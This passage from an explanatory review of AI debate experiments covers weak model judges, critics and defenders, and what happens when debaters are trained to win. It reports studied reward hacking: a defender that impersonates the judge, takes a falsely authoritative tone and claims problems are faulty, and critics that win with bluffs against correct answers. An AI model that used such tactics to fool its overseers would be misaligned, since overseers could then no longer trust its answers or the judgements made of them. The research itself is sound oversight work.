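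In their next paper, they and Naman Goyal blamed faulty tests instead. They had found problems in 57% of the benchmark's tasks, so some of the accepted programs may have been correct. Faulty tests can't be the whole explanation, because the speeches had also added nothing on a set of logic puzzles, which don't depend on such tests.

The next paper, by Elasky and colleagues, found a benefit. They dropped the second program and used a defender and a critic that was free to agree. They also moved to harder tasks and mostly stronger models, so the change in results has several possible causes. The code tasks were 976 competition problems, and the logic tasks were 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and must then produce the next grid exactly. In each pair of models, the stronger one played both defender and critic and the weaker one judged.

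The table gives macro-F1 scores. The critic's score is calculated from the published counts of its decisions to agree or disagree, with each decision treated as a verdict.

| Stronger model / judge | Task | Critic | Judge, answer only | Judge, consultancy | Judge, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
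| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points in the first three pairs. The differences in the other two pairs, 1.4 and −0.2 points, were not significant, though the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than three to five points.

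As described earlier, false endorsements fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points as a share of all verdicts in the three successful pairs. False rejections changed by less than three points. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell from 61% to 33%.

In June, a rewritten version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* added olympiad mathematics. Debate beat consultancy on this task for the larger Qwen pair (0.69 against 0.54) and for gpt-oss (0.75 against 0.68), so it had now beaten consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and task. But judges who saw only the answer scored 0.64 and 0.75, so the defender's speeches in consultancy had made both judges worse. For gpt-oss, debate only matched the answer-only score. Across all eight combinations, debate improved on that baseline in at most four.

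### Checking the critic or copying it

Elasky and colleagues argue that two conditions separate the pairs that gained from those that did not. The critic must be better at classifying answers than the judge is when the judge sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so this alone was not enough for a gain.

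The table shows the first condition clearly. The critic scored 12 to 20 points higher than the unaided judge in the three pairs that gained, about the same in the smaller Qwen pair, and lower in the gpt-oss pair.

For the second condition, Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had done any checking of its own. Judges in the successful pairs had checked in 88–100% of cases after a consultancy or debate, and in at least 78% when they saw only the answer. The gpt-oss judge had checked in 82% of cases after a consultancy, 31% after a debate, and 16% when it read the critique without the later speeches. The smallest Qwen judge had checked in 67%, 53% and 25% of cases respectively. No person had confirmed Claude's labels, but a few doubtful labels could not explain a fall from 82% to 16%.

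In one successful case, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. It rejected a request as impossible only if s was less than n or too large. When the Qwen judge saw the program alone, it reran the sample inputs, ticked them off in a table and accepted the program. The critic then pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, when every other node is a child of the root. The judge rederived this and tried n = 3 and s = 3. The program would have accepted this request even though the smallest total for three nodes is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and the judge changed its verdict.

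In one failure from the gpt-oss pair, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The reply was a table listing n = 0 as a special case that the program handled. The program had no such case and printed 4 instead of 1. The judge accepted the reply with a stated confidence of 0.99, though tracing three lines of code by hand would have shown that it was wrong.

Copying the critic's verdict would explain the overall scores just as well as checking would, even though checking looks decisive in these transcripts. A judge can write out a check and still follow the critic. A judge that always followed the critic would get exactly the critic's score, so it would gain only when the critic was the better classifier. The three judges that gained did finish within about three points of their critics. In the June version, the researchers suspect that much of what the judge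 does is "just rubber stamping", even though its instructions tell it to check for itself.

The gpt-oss judge fits poorly with the idea that judges who do not check defer to the critic. If it had deferred, its score would have dropped towards 0.73, but it stayed at 0.79. Ignoring the critic was sensible in this case because the critic was worse than the judge.

Cases where the critic is wrong show whether a judge is copying the critic or checking its claims. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it got right) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. A judge that always copied the critic would have a recall of 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong. A judge that ignored the critic would have about the same recall in both cases, if the questions were equally hard. This judge was somewhere in between.

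If those two figures held for any critic, the judge's overall recall with a critic that is right a share p of the time would be

0.875p + 0.466(1 − p).

This comes to about 0.83 for a critic that is right 90% of the time and 0.75 for one that is right 70% of the time, so each ten-point increase in the critic's accuracy would raise the judge's accuracy by about four points.

The calculation is only illustrative, because the questions a good critic gets wrong are likely to be hard. The judge might have done badly on them even without a critic, so the critic's error may account for only part of the drop to 0.466. This selection effect also makes comparisons between this pair and gpt-oss (0.903 and 0.564) or the smaller Qwen pair (0.775 and 0.522) unreliable. Comparing the judge's verdicts on the same questions with and without the critic would remove most of the problem.

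A judge's own checking can also make its decisions worse. In one debate about a correct program, both sides described the code accurately, but the Qwen judge overruled them. It claimed that the program would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line just above ruled this out. Its instructions had told it to distrust the defender and trace the code independently, and Elasky and colleagues suspect that this encouraged it to invent the fault. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) asked judges to reason step by step before deciding, accuracy fell or stayed the same. They suggest that a weak judge's own reasoning may displace better reasoning from the debaters.

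A small experiment, *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, measured something similar with debates about invented countries. The debaters had a description of each country and the judge didn't, but the judge could ask a fixed number of factual questions of another model that had the description. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Questions allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
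|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B as judge | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not run |

About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes began when the fact-checker wrongly marked a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater as false. For instance, the judge asked whether a country had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that it had paid and mentioned no dispute, but the fact-checker answered no. The smaller judge mostly went wrong by confirming a true but irrelevant claim from the dishonest debater and then accepting the rest of that debater's case.

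A better fact-checker would fix the larger judge's problem. The smaller judge's mistake is harder to fix, because its check was accurate but it had chosen the wrong thing to check. The result for 20 questions comes from only 39 debates, so it is weak evidence that enough checking removes the harm. Still, a judge with one or two checks may plausibly give them too much weight. Whether a judge should check or trust depends on how good its checks are compared with the critic's word. A weak judge may give better verdicts by trusting an honest, capable critic, but the same trust would leave it defenceless against a dishonest one.

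### Checking inside the defender's frame

Some judges check a wrong answer extensively and still accept it, because they check it only within the defender's framing. Elasky and colleagues call this frame inheritance. The judge adopts the defender's rule, or its way of dividing up the problem, and confirms that the answer follows from it without asking whether the rule fits the original problem.

In one of the logic puzzles, the defender said that the output grid consisted of four copies of the input, some of them flipped. Opus 4.5, judging after a consultancy, compared rows of the answer with rows of the input, found that they matched, and accepted the answer. The rows did match, but the rule was wrong, and the answer had 165 incorrect cells. The third of the puzzle's worked examples would have ruled out the four-copies rule immediately.

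In the debate on the same puzzle, the critic objected that the input could not appear more than once in the output, but later dropped the point. The judge, who could see the five worked examples throughout, went back to the objection, found exactly one copy of the input in each example and rejected the answer. The objection was useful because it did not come from the defender's description of the puzzle.

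On the logic puzzles, frame inheritance appeared in 89–100% of the false endorsements, depending on the judge and the protocol. It was less common on code. The gpt-oss judge and the smallest Qwen judge mostly skipped the checking and repeated a speaker's claims as confirmed. Many judges also ran only the test inputs that one speaker had supplied, which is a milder version of the same fault.

Critics also inherit the defender's framing. When a critic wrongly agreed with the defender, the reviewing model found frame inheritance in 85–100% of the cases it read. A critic that reads the defender's solution before forming a view is exposed to the same framing as the judge. If the critic adopts that framing, the judge receives two arguments for the wrong rule.

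False rejections had a different cause. Judges who rejected right answers had usually done plenty of work, but had derived a slightly wrong rule or followed a faulty argument, and then argued from it. Telling a judge to work harder may therefore reduce false endorsements but produce more false rejections. Elasky and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, asking the judge to compare the defender's account of the problem with the critic's and to name the check that would best distinguish them.

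### What the defence adds

Consultancy shows how the defender's speeches affect the judge when there is no critic. The table below gives the approximate shares of wrong and right answers the judge accepted, in that order, calculated from the paper's error counts. It omits the Gemini pair because that pair's consultancies did not always start from the same answers.

| Stronger model / judge | Answer only | Answer and defence | Answer and critique | Full debate |
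|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5, logic | 41%, 65% | 70%, 96% | 49%, 99% | 47%, 99% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B, code | 64%, 94% | 61%, 95% | 30%, 95% | 33%, 95% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B, code | 40%, 95% | 42%, 93% | 46%, 95% | 42%, 95% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 32%, 79% | 38%, 84% | 32%, 83% | 43%, 88% |

When Opus was the judge, the defence raised its acceptance rate by about 30 percentage points for both right and wrong answers. Opus got no better at telling them apart, but its accuracy rose because about 60% of the answers were right. The defence had a similar but smaller effect on the smallest Qwen judge, and hardly any on the other two.

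The critique had a more selective effect on the larger Qwen pair, where acceptance of wrong answers fell from 64% to 30% while acceptance of right ones stayed about the same. With Opus, it mainly led an overcautious judge to accept right answers. Debate reduced Opus's false endorsements compared with consultancy, but not compared with showing it the answer alone. For someone mainly concerned with false endorsement, showing Opus no speeches would therefore have worked slightly better, although it would have rejected about a third of the right answers.

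Adding the replies rarely changed the verdict in the successful pairs. Verdicts with and without them agreed in 99.2% of cases for Gemini, 96.3% for the larger Qwen pair and 94.1% for Opus. Only the smallest Qwen judge changed many of its verdicts. The replies turned 104 of its rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but its score did not improve because it accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones. For the Opus pair, the replies raised the cost from about $0.76 to $1.55 a puzzle.

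The design left little room for a reply to help. A defender's reply is most useful against a false objection, and these critics seldom made one. The Opus critic attacked a right answer in 1.7% of debates. After reading the critique alone, the judge wrongly rejected an answer in 0.8% of debates, so even a perfect defence could have corrected only those errors. Most of the remaining errors were wrong answers that the judge accepted. The critic had also agreed with about a fifth of the wrong Opus answers, and since neither side could change position, both defended the same wrong answer in the later speeches of those debates.

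Critics sometimes repeated a mistake after the defender had corrected it. One critic misread a 6 in the defender's grid as a 7 and called it an illegal colour. The defender quoted the row correctly, but the critic repeated the accusation. Another critic left out a step while tracing a correct program, and presented the same faulty trace again after the defender pointed out the omission.

Earlier results on replies are mixed. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference between one round of debate and three, or between debaters speaking at the same time and in turn, even though speaking in turn gives one side the last word. Khan and colleagues had also found that extra rounds did not help on the hidden stories. But the human judges in the 2023 experiment made a third of their mistakes after stopping the debate too soon for a reply. None of these experiments trained the debaters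 against the judge. Such training can teach the critic to win with false objections, which gives replies more to correct.

### How far the results reach

Julian Michael, commenting on the June version, objected that a critic who is free to agree is not an adversary. Michael said the arrangement is closer to a "scaffolded grader", meaning a grader with extra machinery around it. The researchers accepted that their debate was not adversarial. They had chosen this design for a fair comparison with a consultant who also picks its own position, and they plan to train models on both kinds of debate.

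The objection limits what the result can show about oversight. If the judge scores within about three points of the critic, the critic's verdict could serve as the reward without a judge. The judge is still needed because the critic is the stronger model, the one that needs supervising, and may not always be honest. The judge has to be able to catch a critic that is wrong or lying, and it gets little practice at this with cooperative critics. The recall of 0.466 is the closest these experiments come to measuring that ability, and it is low even allowing for the harder questions.

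The critic might not stay cooperative for long during training. Under the reward scheme the researchers describe, the two sides win or lose when they disagree, get nothing when they agree on a right answer, and both lose when they agree on a wrong one. So a critic gets nothing for agreeing with a right answer, but may be rewarded for objecting to it if the judge is easy to fool.

Another weakness is that the study has only five pairs, so Elasky and colleagues present their two conditions as a hypothesis. Both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in two, so the data can't show whether either one would be enough alone. Testing a pair with a superior critic and a judge that never checks would help separate them. It would also help to show the judge the critic's verdict alone and then add the reasons, since a judge that merely copies the verdict would gain nothing from the reasons.

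The size of the gain also depends on how well the judge does without a critic. For the larger Qwen pair on code, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the researchers removed the instructions to be sceptical. It fell to 3.3 when they kept the instructions but let the 122B model judge as well. With both changes it was 1.9 and no longer significant. The score after a debate stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 throughout, while the score after a consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.82. The 7.3-point figure is probably the fairest estimate for the weaker judge, because the original instructions had lowered its scores. For the gpt-oss judge, however, the simpler instructions lowered scores, partly because it then produced more verdicts in a format the software could not read.

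Finally, the judge and critic in every pair came from the same model family. A reader of the June version pointed out that this could bias the results in either direction. A judge may follow arguments more easily when they come from a model in its own family, which would make debate look better than it is with unrelated models. The judge and critic may also miss the same faults, which would make debate look worse. The researchers think the second effect is more likely and said they would test pairs from different families. Those pairs may still miss the same faults, because the errors of leading models from different companies overlapped strongly in the study of model judges described earlier.

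## What happens to the judge when debaters are trained to win

The judges described so far mostly read arguments from models not trained to persuade them. Training changes the arguments a judge reads. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of ordinary wrong ones, but accepts 90% of wrong answers written in a certain style, such as repeatedly assuring the reader that every step is standard. If an untrained defender uses that style for 1% of wrong answers, the false endorsement rate is 0.99 × 20% + 0.01 × 90% = 20.7%, and J (the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones) is about 0.69.

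Judge hacking can arise without any intention to deceive, because training can find a weakness like this even when few tests would reveal it, as it did with the arithmetic checker that accepted answers containing "python". If everything the defender writes ends up triggering the weakness, the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so J is 0 even though the judge has not changed.

In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something else in the training prevents it. A critic might prevent this, because it is rewarded for exposing wrong answers that the judge would have accepted. But because the critic also trains on the judge's verdicts, it may learn to make the judge reject right answers.

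### An encouraging early result

In the first successful experiment of this kind, training the debaters made the judge more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to win debates about short stories that the judge could not read. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they had fine-tuned on earlier human verdicts. It was right 4 percentage points more often with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned to imitate existing debates. Similar training for consultants did not detectably improve the judge's accuracy.

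After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the stories and the consultants quoted about 70% fewer, although the consultants' figure was very noisy. The debaters' success also carried over to a different judge. Across stages of training, their win rates with the training judge and with an ordinary GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants apparently learned some habits that worked only on the judge they trained with.

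Replies contributed little to this result, since the judge was just as accurate after one turn, when neither side could answer the other, as after two. The judge was right 75% of the time when it read separate cases from two consultants together, against 77% for debate, so most of the benefit seems to have come from seeing evidence for both answers. As with the other experiments that hid the story from the judge, the result may not carry over to problems the judge can already see in full. The training was also fairly short, with two rounds of learning from the judge's preferences, and Arnesen and colleagues assigned the debaters their sides.

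### Training without a critic

When there is no critic, training can make a judge's verdicts much less reliable without improving the answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer school maths problems and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while the share that were right stayed at about 20%. In one run, J fell from 0.31 to 0.06.

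Zhou kept the accuracy low on purpose, by switching off the model's extended reasoning, because the possible damage depends on how many answers are wrong. If a share x of answers is right, the judge overstates the model's accuracy by

(1 − x) × false endorsement rate − x × false rejection rate.

The overstatement can never exceed 1 − x. In the main experiment, this limit was 79 percentage points and the overstatement reached 74. When the model could reason at length and started with 84% of its answers right, the limit was 16 points and the overstatement was 9.

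The answers themselves had become more convincing. The original judge, frozen before training, accepted 65% of the model's wrong answers at first and 89% later. The wrong answers it accepted got shorter on average, so a preference for long answers cannot explain the change. Acceptance of wrong answers also rose among judges that had taken no part in the training, from 48% to 57% for a Llama model, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model, and from 57% to 77% for a larger Qwen model. In a control run that rewarded the model for right answers instead of accepted ones, the judge's verdicts did not become inflated, which suggests that rewarding the model for the judge's acceptance caused the inflation.

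Telling the judge to recompute the answer did not help much, since it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was shown, it accepted only 1.2% of them. The judge could solve 93% of these problems, but seeing the answer first had influenced its working.

This remedy depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. On programming tasks, it made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. Zhou did not test a critic, which would be most useful when the judge cannot produce a reliable answer to compare with the defender's.

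### The Google DeepMind experiment

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic protects a judge through a long run of reinforcement learning. The policy (the model in training) was of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed frozen, so it could not adapt to the arguments it read. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out validation problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers chose this pairing to imitate a future in which each generation of models supervises the training of the next.

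The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition in which every question has a final answer that a program can check. One debate in training went as follows:

1. The policy, acting as defender, read a problem, reasoned privately and wrote a visible solution with a final answer.
2. The same policy, now with the critic's instructions, read the problem and the visible solution, reasoned privately and wrote a critique under a word limit.
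3. The judge read the problem, the solution and the critique, and its eight votes set the two rewards described earlier, r for the defender and 1 − r for the critic.
4. The training algorithm used these rewards to adjust the one policy that played both roles.

Because a final verdict doesn't show which speech led to it, Kenton and colleagues chose one turn at random in each debate and sampled several versions of it, keeping everything before it the same. They ran the debate from each version to a verdict and trained the policy only on the turn they had varied. About half of each batch trained the defender and the rest trained the critic.

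They compared this with two other kinds of training. In one, the judge voted on the defender's solution without a critique. In the other, a program gave a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the true one and 0 if it didn't. The second shows roughly how well the policy could have done with a perfect judge.

### A higher peak that lasts

Without a critic, the defender's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked early and then fell. The judge's MCC, the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, declined steadily. With a critic, the MCC took much longer to fall. The defender's accuracy rose more slowly but reached a higher peak and stayed close to it.

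| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.63% | 3 |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.74% | 4 |
| True answers | 77.30% | 1 |

The critic raised peak accuracy from 72.63% to 74.74%, a gain of 2.11 percentage points. Replacing the judge with true answers raised it to 77.30%, a gain of 4.67 points. Debate therefore closed 45% (2.11 / 4.67) of the gap between an unaided judge and the true answers.

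That percentage is less certain than it looks because it is the ratio of two small differences. Debate would have recovered 24% of the gap if the true peak with a critic were one point lower, and 37% if the single run on true answers had peaked one point higher.

Accuracy after the peak matters more in practice, because someone training a model on questions without known answers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall. With a method that stays near its peak, they do not have to guess when to stop.

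Part of this stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters for debate, to keep the two roles stable, and used only half of each batch to train the defender. A defender that learns more slowly may take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. A run without a critic at the same low learning rate would help separate the effect of slower training from the effect of the critic.

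Slow training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the debaters seem to have stopped improving well before the end. The win rate can stay flat while both sides improve, so Kenton and colleagues also pitted defenders and critics from slightly different stages of training against each other. Later defenders did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against the same defender until about 25%. After that, neither side showed consistent progress.

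### How the defender fooled the judge

Without a critic, the defender increasingly wrote approving comments on its own solution, as if the judge or an opponent had made them. Such comments appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The defender also relied on unproven shortcuts, adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared that a problem was faulty. Over the same period, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. They became more superficial and often repeated the defender's steps without testing them.

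In one of the problems, a boss puts nine letters on top of a secretary's pile one at a time, in numerical order. Whenever there is time, the secretary types the top letter. At lunch a colleague learns only that the secretary has typed letter 8, and has to work out how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon.

The defender reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be on the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and be typed first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the older letters remain, letter 9 has k + 1 possible places in the order, plus the possibility that it has already been typed. Adding up k + 2 over all 128 sets of remaining letters gives 704 possible orders. The judge retraced the defender's count, made the same assumption about letter 9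 and accepted 128.

When training included a critic, the defender did not make a habit of impersonating the judge, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally claimed that a problem was faulty. The judge kept working through the solution and the critique step by step.

A model may need fewer problems to learn tricks that fool a judge than to learn mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on a fifth of the problems, the model that learned from true answers did much worse on new problems than on its training problems. The model that learned from the judge had a smaller gap in reward between the two. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge may make the same exploitable mistakes on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model could learn habits from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool, then use them on all the others.

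Two ways of making the judge's task easier without a critic also failed. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. Making the defender write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues told the defender to give a convincing but wrong answer. It did so at first, but during training the reward taught it to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and its peak accuracy was close to that of the ordinary runs. This is only mild evidence about misaligned models, since a model may give up an instruction in its prompt more easily than a goal it acquired in earlier training.

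### A critic who knows more than it can prove

In the main runs, the critic's reward stopped improving early. To find out whether the critic had reached the limit of its ability, Kenton and colleagues froze the defender and trained the critic separately with the true answers, in two ways.

One critic earned reward for correctly saying whether the defender's answer was right. It learned to do this reasonably well on new problems, so the policy could tell right answers from wrong ones. The other critic earned reward only when the judge reached the correct verdict. It had to support right answers and refute wrong ones, and it improved slowly.

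The two rewards measure performance on different tasks, so their values can't be compared directly. But the second critic's slow progress suggests that the judge limited what a capable critic could achieve. Kenton and colleagues say the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have changed its first opinion too rarely.

This makes the ordinary debate reward look less reassuring. A critic that knows an answer is wrong still has to find an argument this particular judge will accept, and if the judge responds weakly to good arguments, training does less to favour them over bad ones. This also adds a condition to the finding of Elasky and colleagues that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers, because the critic's knowledge helps only if the critic can convey it to the judge.

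### Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), who trained debaters on an easier set of competition problems called MATH. The debaters were a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. One judge was the same Qwen model, and the other was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

The defender's accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on true answers, as Wells and colleagues had expected. But in their longer form of debate, the judge became much less accurate after about 50 training steps. It rejected more and more correct answers because the critic had learned to win with spurious objections. The same happened more slowly with the Qwen judge. Wells and colleagues did only one run of each type.

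A model can learn from a judge that rejects most of its right answers, as long as right answers still score higher than wrong ones. The method Wells and colleagues used compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the average.

The calculation below compares two hypothetical judges when 65% of the answers are right. The critic has learned to exploit one, and the defender has learned to exploit the other.

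| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge's accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited by the critic | 20% | 5% | 46% | 0.15 |
| Exploited by the defender | 98% | 95% | 65% | 0.03 |

The judge that the critic exploits is wrong more than half the time, but it gives the defender a stronger incentive to be right. This follows from Rad and colleagues' equation, in which any positive J moves a model towards right answers. A fall in the judge's accuracy is therefore not enough to tell how much harm the training will do.

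If a critic persuades the judge to reject every answer, all answers earn the same reward and the defender has nothing to learn from. Kenton and colleagues saw the critic hack the judge and accuracy collapse in preliminary runs without limits on the critic.

### Selecting arguments instead of training debaters

Full training runs take a lot of compute, so Arcadia Alignment looked for a way to predict their results with less. Its researchers used best-of-N selection, which samples many outputs from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. For each question they sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and in some tests 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge read the arguments and then estimated the probability that each solution was right.

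They could then make each side stronger without training it. A stronger critic picks, from a larger number of critiques, the one that most lowers the judge's estimate. A stronger defender picks the solution that keeps the highest estimate after the critic has replied. If N solutions are ranked from the lowest score to the highest, the chance of selecting the one in place k with n draws is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

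The top solution out of 50 has a 2% chance with one draw and an 18% chance with ten.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued both sides, and the main judge was a smaller Qwen model. The 28 questions came from programming contests (LiveCodeBench), visual logic puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) and formal proofs in the language Lean. Without a critic, stronger selection raised the judge's approval on the programming questions but lowered the share of correct solutions. On the puzzles, stronger selection without a critic raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic eliminated the drop in correct solutions on the programming questions and also raised accuracy on the proofs.

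However, choosing stronger critiques added almost nothing to average accuracy. It helped on five of the ten programming questions, mostly when the critic could find a numerical counterexample. One of these questions was how many random steps a walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a tree. The proposed formula gave 6 for a tree with a centre and two end points. The correct answer is 5, because the walker takes one step to the first end point, one step back, and three more on average to reach the other.

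A weak critique of this program also calculated 6, wrongly confirming the formula for this case, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique stated that the figure should be 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Selection had found a critique that sounded decisive. Its conclusion that the program was wrong happened to be true, but its figure of 4 was also wrong.

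Arcadia Alignment's results seem to imply that an ordinary, untrained critic is enough. Kenton and colleagues believe instead that the critic must learn alongside the defender, because in preliminary runs a frozen critic did no better than no critic.

The two tests put different demands on the critic. Best-of-N selection chooses among answers to one question at a time, so a defender cannot learn a trick on one question and use it on the next. In reinforcement learning it can, and the impersonation of the judge spread this way. A defender could also learn to get past a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot detect habits that work across questions, and that its samples were too small to show modest benefits from a stronger critic. Its result is therefore weak evidence against training the critic, but the preliminary runs at Google DeepMind are not strong evidence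 for it either.

### When a rebuttal helps

Khan and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues (2024) and Arnesen and colleagues all found no clear benefit from further turns. When Kenton and colleagues added a rebuttal to their 2026 training with the standard judge, preliminary runs again showed no advantage. The judge was already performing well after hearing only the critique.

The result changed when the judge was weakened by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. It was then unlikely to solve the problems alone and had to rely more on the debaters. Without a critic, the defender hacked this judge very quickly. A critique slowed the decline in MCC, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. The defender's accuracy was also lowest without a critic, higher with a critique, and highest with both a critique and a rebuttal. With both, training against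 the weakened judge produced a policy almost as accurate as training against the standard judge with a critique alone.

The weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's but, with the rebuttal, fell at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. This fits the role of J in training, where a low but positive J only slows learning.

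The difference may lie in how often critics make false objections. In the debates of Elasky and colleagues, the untrained critics seldom attacked right answers, so there was little for replies to correct. The weakened judge faced critics that relied heavily on bluffs, which it could not easily dismiss without help.

Arcadia Alignment's experiment also fits this explanation in part. Its critics were told never to concede, so they attacked right solutions as well as wrong ones. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on the programming questions and the logic puzzles, but on the Lean proofs it made the judge approve more often and lowered accuracy. The judge could not run Lean, so if the two sides disagreed about whether a command worked, it may have had little to go on except how confidently each side spoke. A rebuttal can defend a wrong answer as well as a right one, so it helps only if the judge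 can tell which it is defending.

A very weak judge may gain nothing from either side's arguments. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that debate improved on consultancy only for judges above a certain level of capability. The weakened judge in the Google DeepMind experiment may still have been above that level, since it was the same model allowed less reasoning.

### Why the experiments disagree

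The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Task | Judge | Critic | Effect on the judge | Effect on the model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | School maths, about 20% right | Same model as the defender | None | Accepts more wrong answers | Flat |
| Kenton and colleagues, no critic | Competition maths, about 65% right at first | Weaker model | None | MCC falls | Rises, then falls |
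| Kenton and colleagues, debate | The same | Weaker model | Trained, with short critiques | MCC holds much longer | Rises and stays near its peak |
| Wells and colleagues | Easier competition maths | Much weaker model, or the same model | Trained, with longer critiques | Rejects more right answers | Rises |
| Arcadia Alignment | Hard code, puzzles and proofs | Weaker model | Selected, not trained | Depends on the task | Usually higher with a critic |

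Kenton and colleagues emphasise that the Qwen model was close to saturation on MATH, meaning that it already solved problems and judged solutions so well that it had little left to learn. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments), which lowered its accuracy and left room for improvement. Some of the later rise in accuracy may therefore have come from the model learning to work within that limit, which would help explain why accuracy rose so readily even with a failing judge.

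It explains the critic's behaviour less well. When Kenton and colleagues removed the limits on critiques in their own experiment, critics dominated the judge, although the problems were hard and the judge was the same. A 768-token critique can exceed 500 words, more than three times the 150 words they allowed. The limits therefore probably account for much of the difference.

A stronger judge delayed the hacking but did not prevent it. The Llama judge failed faster than the Qwen judge, and the weakened Gemini judge declined faster than the standard one when each received only a critique. Even the Qwen judge, which classified answers almost perfectly at the start, began to reject more correct answers.

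Saturation may still affect the critic by leaving it fewer chances to win honestly. If 65% of the defender's answers are right, the critic can make a justified objection in up to 35% of debates. If training raises the defender's accuracy to 95%, that share falls to 5%, and the critic can win the other debates only by persuading the judge to reject a right answer. A critic rewarded with 1 − r therefore has more reason to mislead the judge as the defender becomes more accurate.

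## What draws judges towards the critic

Misleading objections help a critic only if the judge tends to believe them, but many model judges start out favouring the defender.

### Which way judges lean

A judge that accepts more answers than are right makes more false endorsements than false rejections, so it favours the defender. The table compares the two shares for four of the model pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested. The figures are approximate because they combine each judge's acceptance rates with the defender's average accuracy.

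| Judge | Answers that are right | Accepted, answer only | Accepted after the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 74% | 86% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-20B, code | 68% | 77% | 79% |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 65% | 63% | 65% |
| Opus 4.5, logic | 61% | 56% | 79% |

Without a critique, the larger Qwen judge, the gpt-oss judge and, in the fifth pair, Gemini 3 Flash accepted too many answers, while Opus 4.5 accepted too few. Elasky and colleagues say Opus 4.5 tended to disagree with strong solutions it could not have found itself, since it solves only 29% of the puzzles alone. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3 Flash solves only 12.5% of them and still leans towards the defender.

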